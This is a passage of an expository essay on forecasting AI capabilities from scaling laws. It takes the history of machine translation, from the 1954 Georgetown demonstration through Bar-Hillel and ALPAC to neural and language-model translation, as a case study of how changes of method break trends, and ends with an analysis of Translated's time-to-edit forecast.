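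Careful tuning doesn't make very long extrapolations safe. When the researchers fitted the law to different samples of their own runs, the curves agreed near the data but levelled off at very different floors. This can change which of two designs looks better. One case study compared two places to put a network's normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside it within a steady range. When each design had its own floor, the fitted curves predicted that the older design would overtake the newer one at sizes the researchers had not tested, but with a shared floor the newer design stayed ahead. Both versions predicted the results of the largest models in the study about equally well, so the data could not show which assumption was right.

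### Curves that bend

Some measurements don't follow a single power law at all. In *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), Caballero and colleagues proposed a formula for curves that consist of several straight stretches on logarithmic axes, with smooth bends between them. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, give the version with one bend:

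Q = a + b · C^(−c₀) · (1 + (C/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Q is the measured quantity, C is training compute, and a is the limit that Q approaches. The curve bends around C = d, and f determines how gradually. When C is far below d, the bracket is close to 1, leaving an ordinary power law with exponent c₀. When C is far above d, the bracket is close to (C/d)^(1/f), and the exponent becomes c₀ + c₁. For example, with c₀ = 0.1 and c₁ = 0.4, ten times as much compute removes 21% of the remaining error before the bend and 68% after it.

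The formula can describe many curves that a plain power law can't, including some that fall and then rise. But if every model in the data is far below d, the bracket is close to 1 whatever the values of d and c₁, so the data contain almost no information about where the bend is or what happens after it. To predict the bend, a forecaster needs at least a few models near it, or some other kind of evidence.

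### The forecasts for GPT-4

The best-known advance predictions are in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI accurately predicted the model's final loss on a body of internal code by fitting a power law with a floor to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

GPT-4's developers also predicted how often it would write correct programs for HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of its compute. They extrapolated the average logarithm of the pass rate rather than the pass rate itself. On that scale, a rise from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as a rise from 10% to 100%, so progress is visible long before a model becomes useful. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the method only works on problems that small models solve at least occasionally. The developers left out the 15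 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. Their forecasts were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. Performance on some individual problems got worse with scale, even though the average improved smoothly.

The report also includes a trend that reversed. Hindsight neglect, a task from the Inverse Scaling Prize, describes a bet and asks whether the person was right to take it. Suppose someone pays $5 for a 90% chance of winning $100, and loses. Taking the bet was still sensible, but the larger OpenAI's earlier models were, the more often they based their answers on the outcome. Anyone who extended that trend would have expected GPT-4 to do badly, but it answered almost every question correctly.

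These forecasts are strong evidence because OpenAI made them before training finished. But it chose which ones to publish, and it did not disclose GPT-4's size or training compute, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation.

### From loss to task scores

A common way to forecast a task score goes through the loss in two stages:

1. Train a series of small models and measure each one's loss on the task, usually from the probability that it gives to the correct answers.
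2. Fit a scaling law to these losses and use it to predict the large model's loss.
3. Plot the scores of existing models against their losses, and fit a second curve, often an S-shaped one.
4. Find the predicted loss on that curve and read off the score.

The second curve can include models from other families, which helps if all the small models score at chance level. Meta's researchers used this method for Llama 3 in 2024 and reported that extrapolating across four orders of magnitude of compute only slightly underestimated the largest model's score on a set of school science questions.

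The weakness is that errors from the first stage carry into the second, making the forecast least reliable where an ability is improving fastest. For example, suppose the score on a four-option test is 25% + 75%/(1 + e^(10(L − 1))), where L is the loss on the task. If the forecaster predicts a loss of 1.45 and the true loss is 1.50, the predicted score is only 0.3 percentage points too high. The same error at a true loss of 1.00 makes the predicted score 9 points too high.

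Another difficulty with multiple-choice tests is that a model's score can fall while the probability it gives the right answer rises. Schaeffer and colleagues examined this in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), a sequel to their paper on mirages. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and the best wrong option 1%, with the rest going to words that are not among the options. It answers correctly because the right answer is the most probable option. A larger model gives the right answer 10%, a fivefold increase that a scaling law might have predicted, but it gives the same wrong option 12%, so it answers incorrectly.

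To predict accuracy, a forecaster must also know how the probabilities of the wrong options change with scale on each question. Schaeffer and colleagues followed the calculation from the right answer's log probability to the final score and found that the relation to compute weakened at each step. This agrees with Wei and colleagues' observation that the probabilities of right and wrong answers at first rise together. Forecasters can try to extrapolate the probabilities of the wrong answers too.

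### Other models' scores and extra training

Ruan and colleagues (2024) used existing test scores from about 100 public models instead of training new ones, and called the results observational scaling laws. Models that do well on one standard test tend to do well on others, so a few weighted averages of the scores capture most of the differences between models. Within a family, these averages rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, although some families get more from their compute than others. Finally, they fitted an S-shaped curve linking the averages to performance on the task of interest, using only the weaker models, and extended it to the stronger ones.

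Several abilities that had looked emergent followed smooth curves of this kind. Public models come in many more sizes than any one developer's family, which fills the gaps that made the early graphs hard to interpret. But to use the method, a forecaster needs either the stronger model's scores on other tests or a good estimate of how efficiently its family uses compute, and neither is available for a planned model with a new design.

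Snell and colleagues (2024) looked for advance signs of a jump by fine-tuning small models, which means training them further on examples of the task. A model that scores no better than chance when given only a few examples may beat chance after fine-tuning on thousands. Fine-tuning on more examples allowed weaker models to rise above chance. The researchers measured how the number of examples shifted the point at which models began to beat chance, then extrapolated back to only a few examples to estimate where the jump would come without fine-tuning.

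In some cases this correctly predicted whether models with up to four times as much compute would have the ability. That is useful, but the range is short and might not have covered even the gap between the two largest GPT-3 models.

### How regular are task scores?

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported predictable scaling. On 18 of them (39%), scores closely followed a simple function of the loss. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped, showed no trend or were noisy.

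Small changes in an experiment could also change the result. Scores on a set of common-sense questions rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in another that used some of the same training text and more answer options. On one reading task, models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, looked worse than models trained on a rival collection when researchers measured loss on ordinary web text, but better when they measured it on computer code.

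Krajewski and colleagues are more optimistic. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and skipped the loss altogether, fitting each task's score directly to training compute:

−log(score) = A/C^α

For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled the score so that guessing counts as zero. The formula gives a straight line when −log(score) and compute are both on logarithmic axes, but an S-shaped curve on ordinary ones. Suppose one model scores 10% and another with ten times as much compute scores 30%. Their values of −log(score) are 2.30 and 1.20, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the value by 0.52. The formula then predicts 1.2% for a model with a tenth of the first one's compute, and 53% and 72% after the next two tenfold increases. The gain in score from each tenfold increase first grows and then shrinks, although the same formula applies throughout.

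They fitted this formula on twelve well-known benchmarks, using only models that scored at least five points above chance, and then predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The broken scaling law fitted the small models more closely than their formula did, but predicted the large ones slightly less well on average. As with the two fitness curves in Lenski's experiment, a closer fit to past data did not guarantee a better forecast.

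### Getting more information from failure

A model that fails a task may still have learned part of it. For example, a model that can't finish a proof can still recognise many of the right steps. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) measure this partial learning in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* by showing a model an expert-written solution and recording how well it predicts each next token. One of their 80 measures is how often the expert's token is among the model's five most likely predictions, with more weight on certain tokens.

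They tested this on saved versions of OLMo-3-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. From the first 80,000 training steps, they predicted its scores on ten benchmarks after 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far into training. The average error was less than half that of forecasts based on ordinary loss or on compute, but one of these two simpler methods did better on five of the ten benchmarks. The test followed one model through its training, so it doesn't show whether the measures extrapolate equally well from small models to large ones.

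The same kind of measure works well for the more modest task of choosing between options, which doesn't require knowing what any of the larger models would score. The researchers used tiny models to rank 25 collections of training text by how well a billion-parameter model would do after training on each. With about a hundred-thousandth of the larger model's compute, they put more than 85% of the pairs in the right order. Ranking by the small models' own test scores took roughly 10,000 times as much compute to do equally well.

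Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, give weak models help until they start to succeed. One kind of hint is the first part of a worked solution, and another is the whole solution with random words hidden. In a third, a stronger model influences the choice of each token. The researchers vary the amount of help from none upwards and fit a single curve to all the results. In its simplest form, it is

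score = 1/(1 + e^(−(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)))

Here C is the logarithm of compute and H is the amount of help. Because the formula adds the two, more help has the same effect as more compute. For example, if β₁ is 1 and β₂ is 4, a hint of 0.5 has the same effect as a hundredfold increase in compute. The forecaster can therefore give small models large hints to see how the curve rises, then set H to zero to predict how a large model will do without help. The full version also allows for a minimum and a maximum score.

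The most demanding test used Delphi, a series of models trained at twelve compute budgets, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The largest model was trained with 10^23 FLOP and scored 25.9%. The researchers predicted this score to within three percentage points using models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth of the compute. These small models all scored close to zero on their own, so the researchers used hints from a stronger model to make the prediction. An ordinary S-shaped curve fitted without hints gave an estimate 12 points too low, even when the fit included models trained with 10^22 FLOP.

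On several other model families and harder tests, they used only the two kinds of hint that come from a written solution. Across 19 comparisons, some of them with Delphi, the hinted forecast predicted the largest model's score better than the ordinary curve 17 times. In one case, the ordinary curve used two small models to predict a score close to 100%, but the true score was 12%. The hinted forecast missed by three percentage points.

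The main forecasting results are as follows:

| Method | Extrapolation in training compute | Average error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Compute to score directly (Krajewski and colleagues) | up to 6.7 times | 1.5 to 2.0 |
| Two stages, on the same models | up to 6.7 times | 4.4 to 4.7 |
| Predictions of expert solutions (Patel and colleagues) | 18 times, within one run | 2.4 |
| Ordinary loss or compute, on the same run | 18 times, within one run | 5.5 to 5.9 |
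| Hints from a stronger model (van Adrichem and colleagues) | 1,000 times | under 3, one score |
| No hints, same target | 10 times | 12, one score |

### Why do the results disagree?

The studies partly measure different things. Lourie and colleagues sorted tasks by the shape of their curves and did not test forecasts. They counted a sudden S-shaped rise as irregular because such curves are hard to extrapolate, whereas Krajewski's formula is designed to produce S-shapes. Some of the 28 irregular tasks might therefore be predictable with a better formula. Krajewski's formula could not fit others, such as those where scores changed direction, because it only produces rising curves.

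Krajewski and colleagues' choice of models and tasks explains more of their result. They left out models that scored near chance, where a forecast is hardest and perhaps most valuable. They also kept the training recipe and the mixture of text fixed. That is reasonable for a developer who plans to scale up one recipe, but the results give little evidence about a competitor's model or one built three years later.

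GSM8K, which appears in both optimistic studies, shows how much a forecast's accuracy depends on whether the small models already solve some of the problems. Krajewski's direct fit missed by 5.6 points on average when extrapolated by a factor of up to 6.7. The ordinary curve for Delphi missed by 12 points over a similar factor of ten. A tenth of Krajewski's training text was worked mathematics, and the models had begun to solve the problems within the range used for the fit. The Delphi models still scored about 2% or less below 10^22 FLOP. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models on C4 alone, maths and coding scores stayed at chance too. The distance of an extrapolation is therefore a poor guide to its reliability, and a forecast over a factor of 1,000 can be more reliable than one over a factor of ten if the small models provide more information.

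Chance in the smaller training runs also affects forecasts. When Van Adrichem and colleagues averaged three runs with different random seeds at each budget below the largest, the average error across their Delphi forecasts was 3.3 points, compared with 10.2 with a single run per budget. This fits the evidence that individual runs can gain or miss an ability by luck.

All of these are back-tests on existing models, and such tests tend to overstate how well a method works. Van Adrichem and colleagues, for example, chose the shape of their curve after looking at how all the models in each family behaved, including the largest. Their method also needs problems with worked solutions, and their best result required a stronger model that could already use those solutions. Both are easy to find for school maths. For an ability that no model has yet, a human expert might write the solutions, but there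 would be no stronger model to give hints, and the weakest models often can't use a written hint. Delphi models trained with less than 10^22 FLOP solved at most 12% of the problems, even after reading a full solution with only the final answer left out.

### Reinforcement learning

Almost all of these results concern pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now also put a lot of compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. Krajewski and colleagues warn that later training of this kind can change task scores in ways their formula doesn't cover.

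Reinforcement learning does have its own regularities. Jones (2021) trained programs to play a board game on boards of different sizes. The curve of playing strength against compute had the same S-shape on every board and only shifted towards more compute as the board grew. Experiments on small boards, which took less compute, were therefore informative about larger ones.

In a large set of experiments on language models, reported in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri and colleagues (2025) found that the share of problems solved follows an S-shaped curve as training continues. They predicted the later part of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours from its first half. Some changes to the training method moved the ceiling of the curve, while others only affected how quickly a model approached it. A method that was ahead early could therefore end up behind, much as the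 two placements of normalisation layers swapped rank when each had its own floor.

Patel and colleagues found something similar when they followed OLMo-3-7B-Think, a version of their 7-billion-parameter model that learns to reason through problems, during its training after pretraining. They extrapolated their measures of how well it predicted expert solutions to nearly twice the training compute, with an average error of about 4% of the range the measures had covered. These measures largely tracked the model's test scores, but the researchers did not forecast the scores.

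The experiments with language models mostly extend a single run by a factor of about two, which is much easier than using small models to predict what reinforcement learning will do for a far larger one. A model can only learn from rewards that it sometimes earns. If it solves a type of problem once in 10,000 attempts and makes 100 attempts at each problem, it will earn a reward on about 1% of the problems. If a larger model succeeds once in 100 attempts, it will earn a reward on about 63%. Both models would score near zero on an ordinary test with one attempt per problem, but the larger one would have far more rewards to learn from. Reinforcement learning could therefore turn a small, smooth difference in pretraining into a large difference in the final score.

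## Did new methods break the trends in machine translation?

Forecasters who extrapolate from small models assume that developers will keep roughly the same method as they scale it up, but over several decades developers usually change it. Machine translation is a good case for studying the effect of such changes, because researchers have worked on it since about 1950 and have replaced their basic method three times. They began with hand-written rules, turned to statistics around 1990 and to neural networks around 2016, and now mostly use general language models.

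### The 1954 demonstration

In January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed journalists in New York a computer that translated Russian sentences into English. The computer stored a dictionary of 250 word stems and endings, each with at most two English equivalents, and six rules for choosing between the equivalents and ordering the words (Hutchins, 2004, *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*). The Russian stem "ugl-", for example, can mean coal or angle. A code in its dictionary entry made the program check the word's ending. The ending "-a" carried a code for the second equivalent, so the program printed "angle".

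Most of the 60 or so sentences were about chemistry. Léon Dostert, the Georgetown linguist who helped lead the project, told reporters that machine translation in important areas of several languages might be "an accomplished fact" in five years, or perhaps three. One newspaper also reported a prediction that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words, though Hutchins notes that nobody knows whether Dostert put it that way.

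That prediction multiplies the vocabulary by 80 but the rules by only 17. It assumes, by a kind of additive reasoning, that new words bring few new difficulties. But words in a larger dictionary have more possible meanings, and the right one depends on the surrounding words. The demonstration gave the Russian preposition "k" two English equivalents, "to" and "for", out of the many that a full dictionary would need.

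Dostert had only one result, on sentences his own team had chosen, so his forecast was not really a trend extrapolation. At least one writer at the time, Neil Macdonald, was more careful. He compared the experiment to Kitty Hawk, where the Wright brothers made their first short flights.

### "The box was in the pen"

The field grew quickly after that. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel (1960) estimated that it had the equivalent of about three full-time researchers in 1952 and spent not much more than $10,000 that year. By 1958 it had between 200 and 250 researchers and spent about $3 million. He thought researchers had solved many problems, but only the simplest ones, and that this early success had created the illusion that a working system was near.

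His main argument is in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960). In his example, a child called John looks for his toy box and finds it, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." "Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. Readers choose the enclosure at once because they know a toy box fits inside a playpen but not inside a writing pen. Neither the grammar nor the dictionary contains this fact, and the surrounding sentences don't help because they don't mention size.

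Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program could make this choice. Colleagues who heard the argument usually suggested giving the machine the missing knowledge. He replied that the machine would need a universal encyclopedia, which he called "utterly chimerical". People know infinitely many facts, in the sense that anyone who knows a room has eight chairs also knows it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on. They infer such facts when they need them, and nobody had seriously proposed a way for a machine to do the same.

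This is a good argument that nobody could type in all the necessary facts. It is much weaker as an argument about every imaginable program, because the lack of a serious proposal in 1960 is weak evidence about what people might propose later.

The appendix also contains an explicit argument against linear extrapolation. A Russian sentence of twenty words might have tens of thousands of possible English renderings if every combination of word meanings counts. A program that settles sixteen of the words and leaves three options for each of the other four cuts this to 3^4, or 81. If there were 30,000 renderings at the start, the program has eliminated 99.7% of them and seems nearly finished. But on a logarithmic scale, which is closer to counting the ambiguous words, it has covered only 57% of the distance to a single rendering.

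The four remaining words are also likely to be the hardest. Bar-Hillel expected the last 20% of a job to take many times as much effort as the first 80%, with a few per cent remaining out of reach for ever. Someone who extrapolates linearly expects the last 20% to take a quarter of the effort of the first 80%. Bar-Hillel called this mistake the "80% fallacy", a phrase he borrowed from earlier researchers.

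### The ALPAC report

The best-known assessment of the early work is ALPAC (1966), a report by a committee that advised the US government on automatic language processing. It reprinted four systems' recent translations of the same Russian article about space biology next to sentences from the 1954 demonstration. The 1954 sentences were more readable, even though US agencies had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related subjects over ten years.

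The comparison was unfair to the newer systems because they had to translate ordinary scientific prose, while the 1954 system did not. The committee knew this and called the early results "deceptively encouraging". Plotting both sets of output on one graph would have given a meaningless trend, because the difficulty of the test had also changed.

Other evidence in the report was less ambiguous. In a reading test on physics documents, readers of unedited machine translations were 21% slower and had 29% lower comprehension than readers of human translations. Machine translations corrected by an editor cost the US Air Force $36 per 1,000 Russian words, while human contract translators charged $33.

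ALPAC concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It conceded that success might come suddenly, but thought this very unlikely. Victor Yngve, a researcher at MIT, gave the committee a forecast that now looks like the best of the period. He was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical, but said the necessary knowledge was missing and that it was "anybody's guess" how soon anyone would obtain it.

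The committee's forecast held for a long time, but it also affected the outcome. According to *ALPAC* (Hutchins, 1996), the committee's report ended substantial US funding for machine translation for some twenty years. It is therefore hard to know how much of the slow progress came from the difficulty of the problem and how much from the loss of funding.

### Statistical translation

Around 1990, researchers at IBM stopped writing rules and began to estimate translations from existing ones, mainly the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which appear in both English and French. To translate a French sentence f, their program searched for the English sentence e with the highest value of

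P(e) × P(f | e)

P(f | e) is the probability that a translator would turn e into f, and the researchers estimated it from paired translations. P(e) is the probability that an English writer would produce e. It comes from a language model, which was then a table of how often short sequences of words occur, and can be estimated from English text alone. For the French "la maison verte", P(f | e) might be about equal for "the house green" and "the green house", but P(e) is much higher for "the green house". Later phrase-based systems translated several words at a time instead of one.

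Bar-Hillel had considered and rejected choosing translations by frequency. He doubted that anyone could collect reliable counts cheaply and warned that the output would read smoothly, making its mistakes hard to notice. Cheaper computers and the growth of digital text removed the first problem. People could have anticipated this from the falling cost of computing, though not from the record of translation quality up to 1966. Yngve had already relied on falling computing costs to argue that automatic translation would be economical if it proved possible.

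Statistical translation then produced a regular trend of its own. Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007), in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, trained language models at Google on up to 2 trillion tokens, which gave them counts for as many as 300 billion word sequences. Each doubling of the text raised BLEU, the word-overlap score, by a nearly constant amount. A formula for this is

BLEU = a + b · log₂(amount of text)

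where b is the gain from one doubling. The graph is a straight line if the axis for text is logarithmic and the axis for BLEU is ordinary. On two ordinary axes it flattens quickly. If b were half a point, for example, a gain of ten points would require twenty doublings, or about a million times as much text.

A developer could use this line to decide whether more text was worth its cost, but the next large improvement came from a different method.

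### Neural translation

A neural translation system of the 2010s was a single network trained on paired translations. One part of it converted the original sentence into lists of numbers, and another part wrote the translation one piece at a time, while a mechanism called attention determined which parts of the original mattered most at each step. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, compared such a network with phrase-based systems. They used English text of 385.7 million words with its Spanish translation, and trained each system on 1/1024 of it, then 1/512, and so on up to the whole. One version of the phrase-based system also had a large language model built from extra Spanish text. These are some of the BLEU scores:

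| Training text (million English words) | Phrase-based | Phrase-based with large language model | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 16.4 | 21.8 | 1.6 |
| 3.0 | 21.2 | 26.2 | 14.7 |
| 12.1 | 23.5 | 27.9 | 22.4 |
| 24.1 | 24.7 | 28.6 | 25.7 |
| 96.4 | 26.9 | 29.6 | 29.2 |
| 385.7 | 28.6 | 30.4 | 31.1 |

When trained on the least text, the network produced fluent Spanish unrelated to the original. It translated a phrase about a Republican strategy against Obama's re-election as one about a coordinating body and self-determination. When trained on 12 million words or more, it translated the phrase correctly.

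A researcher who tested both methods on less than 10 million words and kept the better one would have chosen the phrase-based system, which was the wrong choice for anyone with a lot of text. Extrapolating both trends would have given a better answer. Between 0.4 and 3 million words, the neural system gained about 4.4 points each time the amount of text doubled, while the phrase-based system gained 1.6. On a logarithmic axis for text, straight lines through each system's scores at those two sizes cross at about 15 million words, roughly where Koehn and Knowles found that the neural system took the lead.

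The early data were good enough to predict which method would win, but not by how much. The same lines predict a score of 45 for the neural system on the full text, but it scored 31.1. They predict 32 for the phrase-based system, which scored 28.6. Even the phrase-based system's supposedly constant gain shrank, from about 1.6 points per doubling at the start to about 0.8 at the end.

The early part of the neural curve also depended on the network's settings. In *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, Sennrich and Zhang (2019) showed that a network tuned for small datasets needed far less text to beat a phrase-based system than earlier work had suggested. Poor tuning distorts small-scale tests of language models in the same way.

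Average scores also hid serious weaknesses. Koehn and Knowles trained systems on one kind of German text and tested them on another. When trained on medical documents and tested on legal ones, neural systems scored 3.9 and phrase-based systems scored 10.2. Given unfamiliar text, phrase-based systems often left German words in their output, so the reader could see that something was wrong. Neural systems tended to produce fluent but invented text. One trained on translations of the Koran turned the German for "Look around you" into "Take heed of your own souls." Bar-Hillel had warned of a very similar danger in 1960.

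Long sentences were another weakness. In a separate test on English and Spanish news, the neural system led by up to about one point on sentences under 60 tokens. On sentences of 80 tokens or more, it scored 27.7, against 33.9 for the phrase-based system, mostly because its translations were too short. Someone who had tested it only on sentences of ordinary length would have had no reason to expect this.

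Google began to replace its phrase-based translation system with a neural one in 2016. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu et al., 2016) reported that the neural system cut translation errors by an average of 60%. This means that it closed an average of 60% of the gap between the old system and human translators, as measured by human ratings of isolated, fairly simple sentences. The share ranged from 58% for English to Chinese to 87% for English to Spanish.

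*Data and Parameter Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation* (Gordon, Duh and Kaplan, 2021) found that a translation network's loss follows the same kind of power law as a language model's. *Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation* (Ghorbani and colleagues, 2021) found that the two halves of the network, the encoder and the decoder, have different exponents, so the network's total size alone doesn't predict its loss.

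Ghorbani and colleagues also found that a lower loss did not always mean a better BLEU score. Some of their test sentences were originally written in the target language, and human translators had produced the source text from them. On these, both loss and BLEU improved as the networks grew. On sentences originally written in the source language, which is what people normally want to translate, the loss kept falling but BLEU stopped improving beyond a certain network size.

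### Language models as translators

Dedicated translation systems learn from paired translations, which are scarce for most languages. Text in a single language is far more plentiful and can also help. In Koehn and Knowles's table, adding the large language model, which was trained on such text, raised the phrase-based score by 5.4 points with the least paired text and by 1.8 points with the most. General language models rely on unpaired text much more heavily, since it makes up nearly all of their training data.

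The first results, from OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), were poor. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, and its 40 gigabytes of training text included only about 10 megabytes of French because its developers had tried to remove non-English pages. It scored 11.5 BLEU from French to English. From English to French it scored 5, slightly worse than replacing each word with its dictionary equivalent. GPT-3 (2020) had more than 100 times as many parameters, and about 7% of its training text was in languages other than English. It scored 39.2 and 32.6 on the same test when given some example translations.

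The best dedicated system that GPT-3's developers cited scored 45.6 for translation from English to French, so GPT-3 was still well behind in that direction. From French to English, GPT-3 beat the best result they had found, but they suspected that better systems existed. This difference makes sense for a model trained mostly on English text, since writing good English is a large part of translating into it.

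A forecaster comparing GPT-2 with a dedicated translation system in 2019 would have been in much the same position as someone comparing neural and phrase-based systems trained on a million words. In both cases, the newer method was far behind, but it had been tested at a small scale and its scores rose faster. However, the forecaster in 2019 would have had hardly any published curve to extrapolate, because few people had thought of a general language model as a translation system.

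Larger models, more text in other languages and training to follow instructions account for part of the later improvement. The ability to translate also came partly from ordinary examples of translation that nobody had deliberately collected. Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, found over 30 million translated sentence pairs in the training text of Google's PaLM, in at least 44 languages. Removing such text from the training data of smaller models made translation substantially worse, although the effect shrank as the models grew.

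By 2024, general models had overtaken most dedicated systems. In that year's contest at WMT, the main machine translation conference, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet won in 9 of 11 language pairs, as Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) report in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. Most of the 28 entrants also built their systems on a language model, generally by training it further for translation. The best English-to-Spanish systems were close to flawless.

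That result is hard to reconcile with Bar-Hillel's claim that full automation is incompatible with high quality, at least for this pair of languages. He was probably right that translators need knowledge of the world, but he wrongly assumed that somebody would have to write it down for the machine. A model can learn much of it from ordinary text. To test this on a current model, new sentences similar to "The box was in the pen" would be better than the original. That example has been in print since 1960, and the model has probably been trained on discussions of it.

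### How large were the breaks?

Each change of method broke the old trend in the sense that nobody could have predicted the new method's results from that trend. Whether translation quality also jumped depends on the measure.

On the full text in Koehn and Knowles's experiment, the neural system beat the plain phrase-based one by 2.5 BLEU points. Phrase-based systems were by then gaining about 0.8 points each time the paired text doubled, so the neural system's lead equalled the gain from about three doublings, or eight times as much text. Its lead over the phrase-based system with the large language model was only 0.7 points. Measured by BLEU, neural translation was a useful but modest step, which the old method might have matched if enough text had existed. But by Google's human ratings, neural translation removed more than half of the remaining gap to human translators in one step. BLEU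 may have understated the improvement, because it gives little credit for a good translation that uses different words from the reference.

Google's figure also makes the change look more sudden than it was. Neural systems had been improving in research laboratories for about two years before Google switched, and Google's users received those gains in a single update. A graph of the best research system would show a more gradual rise than a graph of Google's product.

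The evidence of a jump in quality is weaker for language models. A general model won 9 of 11 language pairs in a 2024 contest, but the contest compared only systems from that year, so the result does not show whether translation had improved faster than before. Automatic scores are not reliable evidence of this either. Kocmi and colleagues found that the system with the best automatic scores in every language pair did not win every pair when people judged the translations, probably because its developers had used the same metric to choose its output. Detecting a break in the trend would require a measure that means the same thing when methods change, such as the time professional translators spend correcting each word.

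## When will machine translation match human translators?

Translated, a translation company in Rome, has tracked "time to edit" since 2011, the number of seconds per word that professional translators spend checking and correcting a machine translation. In 2022 the company's chief executive, Marco Trombetti, used it to forecast when machines would match human translators. The forecast extends a straight line on ordinary axes, which is the simplest form of linear extrapolation.

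### A straight line to one second

Translated's *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI* uses data from more than 2 billion edits that 136,000 freelance translators made in Matecat, an editing program. TNW's *AI translation firm unveils ‘world-first’ timeline to singularity* (2023) reports that average editing time fell from about 3.5 seconds per word in 2015 to 2 seconds at the time of the forecast. The target was 1 second, roughly the time a top professional takes to check each word of a colleague's translation that needs no changes. Trombetti called this point the singularity, a word that usually refers to machines becoming smarter than people. He expected it before 2030 for the top ten languages and texts of average complexity.

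The company was surprised that the line was so straight. Its researchers had expected progress to slow as machines got closer to matching human translators. They had also expected time to edit to drop suddenly whenever a new type of model replaced an old one, but the graph showed no visible steps.

Translated suggests that each equal step of progress takes exponentially more resources than the one before, and that the resources grew fast enough to pay for it. In symbols,

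time to edit = a − b · log₂(resources)

where b is the number of seconds that each doubling of resources saves. If resources double at regular intervals, time to edit falls along a straight line. The company cites computing power that doubles every two years and training algorithms that became 44 times as efficient between 2012 and 2019. Together these give about nine doublings in seven years. Each doubling would then have saved about 0.17 seconds per word, and the last second would take six more, or 64 times the resources.

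This is only a hypothesis, and another of the company's figures fits it poorly. The amount of text people translate grows by 6.2% a year, so it takes more than eleven years to double. If translated text had been the scarce resource, the line should have flattened.

### Three curves through the same two points

Many curves pass through 3.5 seconds in 2015 and 2 seconds in 2022. With t as the number of years since 2015, three simple ones are:

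- a straight line, 3.5 − 0.214t, which loses the same number of seconds every year
- a constant percentage decline, 3.5 × 0.923^t, which loses 7.7% a year
- a shrinking gap, 1 + 2.5 × 0.877^t, in which the distance to 1 second shrinks by 12.3% a year

| Year | Straight line | Constant percentage decline | Shrinking gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| 2019 | 2.64 | 2.54 | 2.48 |
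| 2022 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2026 | 1.14 | 1.45 | 1.59 |
| 2030 | 0.29 | 1.06 | 1.35 |
| Reaches 1 second | about 2027 | about 2031 | never |

Between 2015 and 2022 the straight line and the shrinking-gap curve are never more than 0.17 seconds apart. The straightness of Translated's measurements from the years in between is some evidence for the line, but a change in the mix of texts could easily hide a difference that small. By 2026 the curves differ by 0.45 seconds, so an average measured the same way this year would be enough to distinguish them.

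"Never" is less pessimistic than it sounds, because the shrinking gap comes within a tenth of a second of the target around 2040. The straight line reaches zero in 2031, which is impossible because even a perfect translation takes time to read. The trend must level off before then, and the straight-line forecast depends on it not doing so before it reaches 1 second.

### What the average leaves out

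Before calculating the average, Translated removed every sentence that the translator had left unchanged. The published average therefore leaves out the most obvious way for machine translation to improve, which is to produce more sentences that need no changes. Suppose translators spend 1 second per word on sentences they leave unchanged and 3.5 on sentences they correct. If the share they leave unchanged rises from 20% to 60%, the average across all sentences falls from 3 seconds per word to 2, but the published average stays at 3.5.

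The average covers only sentences that somebody edited, so it doesn't match the 1-second target, which is the time for a translation that needs no editing. Even if translators had to correct only one sentence in a hundred, the average would depend entirely on those corrections and might never reach 1 second.

The company also dropped sentences that took more than 10 seconds per word, since these suggested an interruption or an unusually difficult text. Some were probably very bad translations, which would have been more common in 2015. Both exclusions probably make progress look slower than it was.

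Other factors limit how far the result generalizes. The data cover jobs into English, French, German, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, all languages with plenty of text and good machine translation. The company sells translation and develops ModernMT, the engine that most of its translators came to use. ModernMT learns from a translator's corrections, so some of the improvement may come from the engine adapting to its user rather than from better translation in general.

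Translated checked two other explanations. The time its translators spent on translations that were already perfect stayed stable, so better software or more practice can't explain much of the fall. The number of errors in the finished work also hardly changed, so the translators had not simply become careless. I think the fall is real but what happens after it is uncertain.

Gradual switching between engines would explain the lack of sudden jumps in the graph more simply than smooth technical progress. Translators could choose their engine and switch when they liked. If a new engine cut time to edit from 3 seconds to 2.4 overnight, and a fifth of translators switched to it each year, the average would fall in a straight line, by 0.12 seconds a year for five years, even though the technology had improved suddenly. Translated itself suggests that gradual switching spread out the effect of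 each new model.

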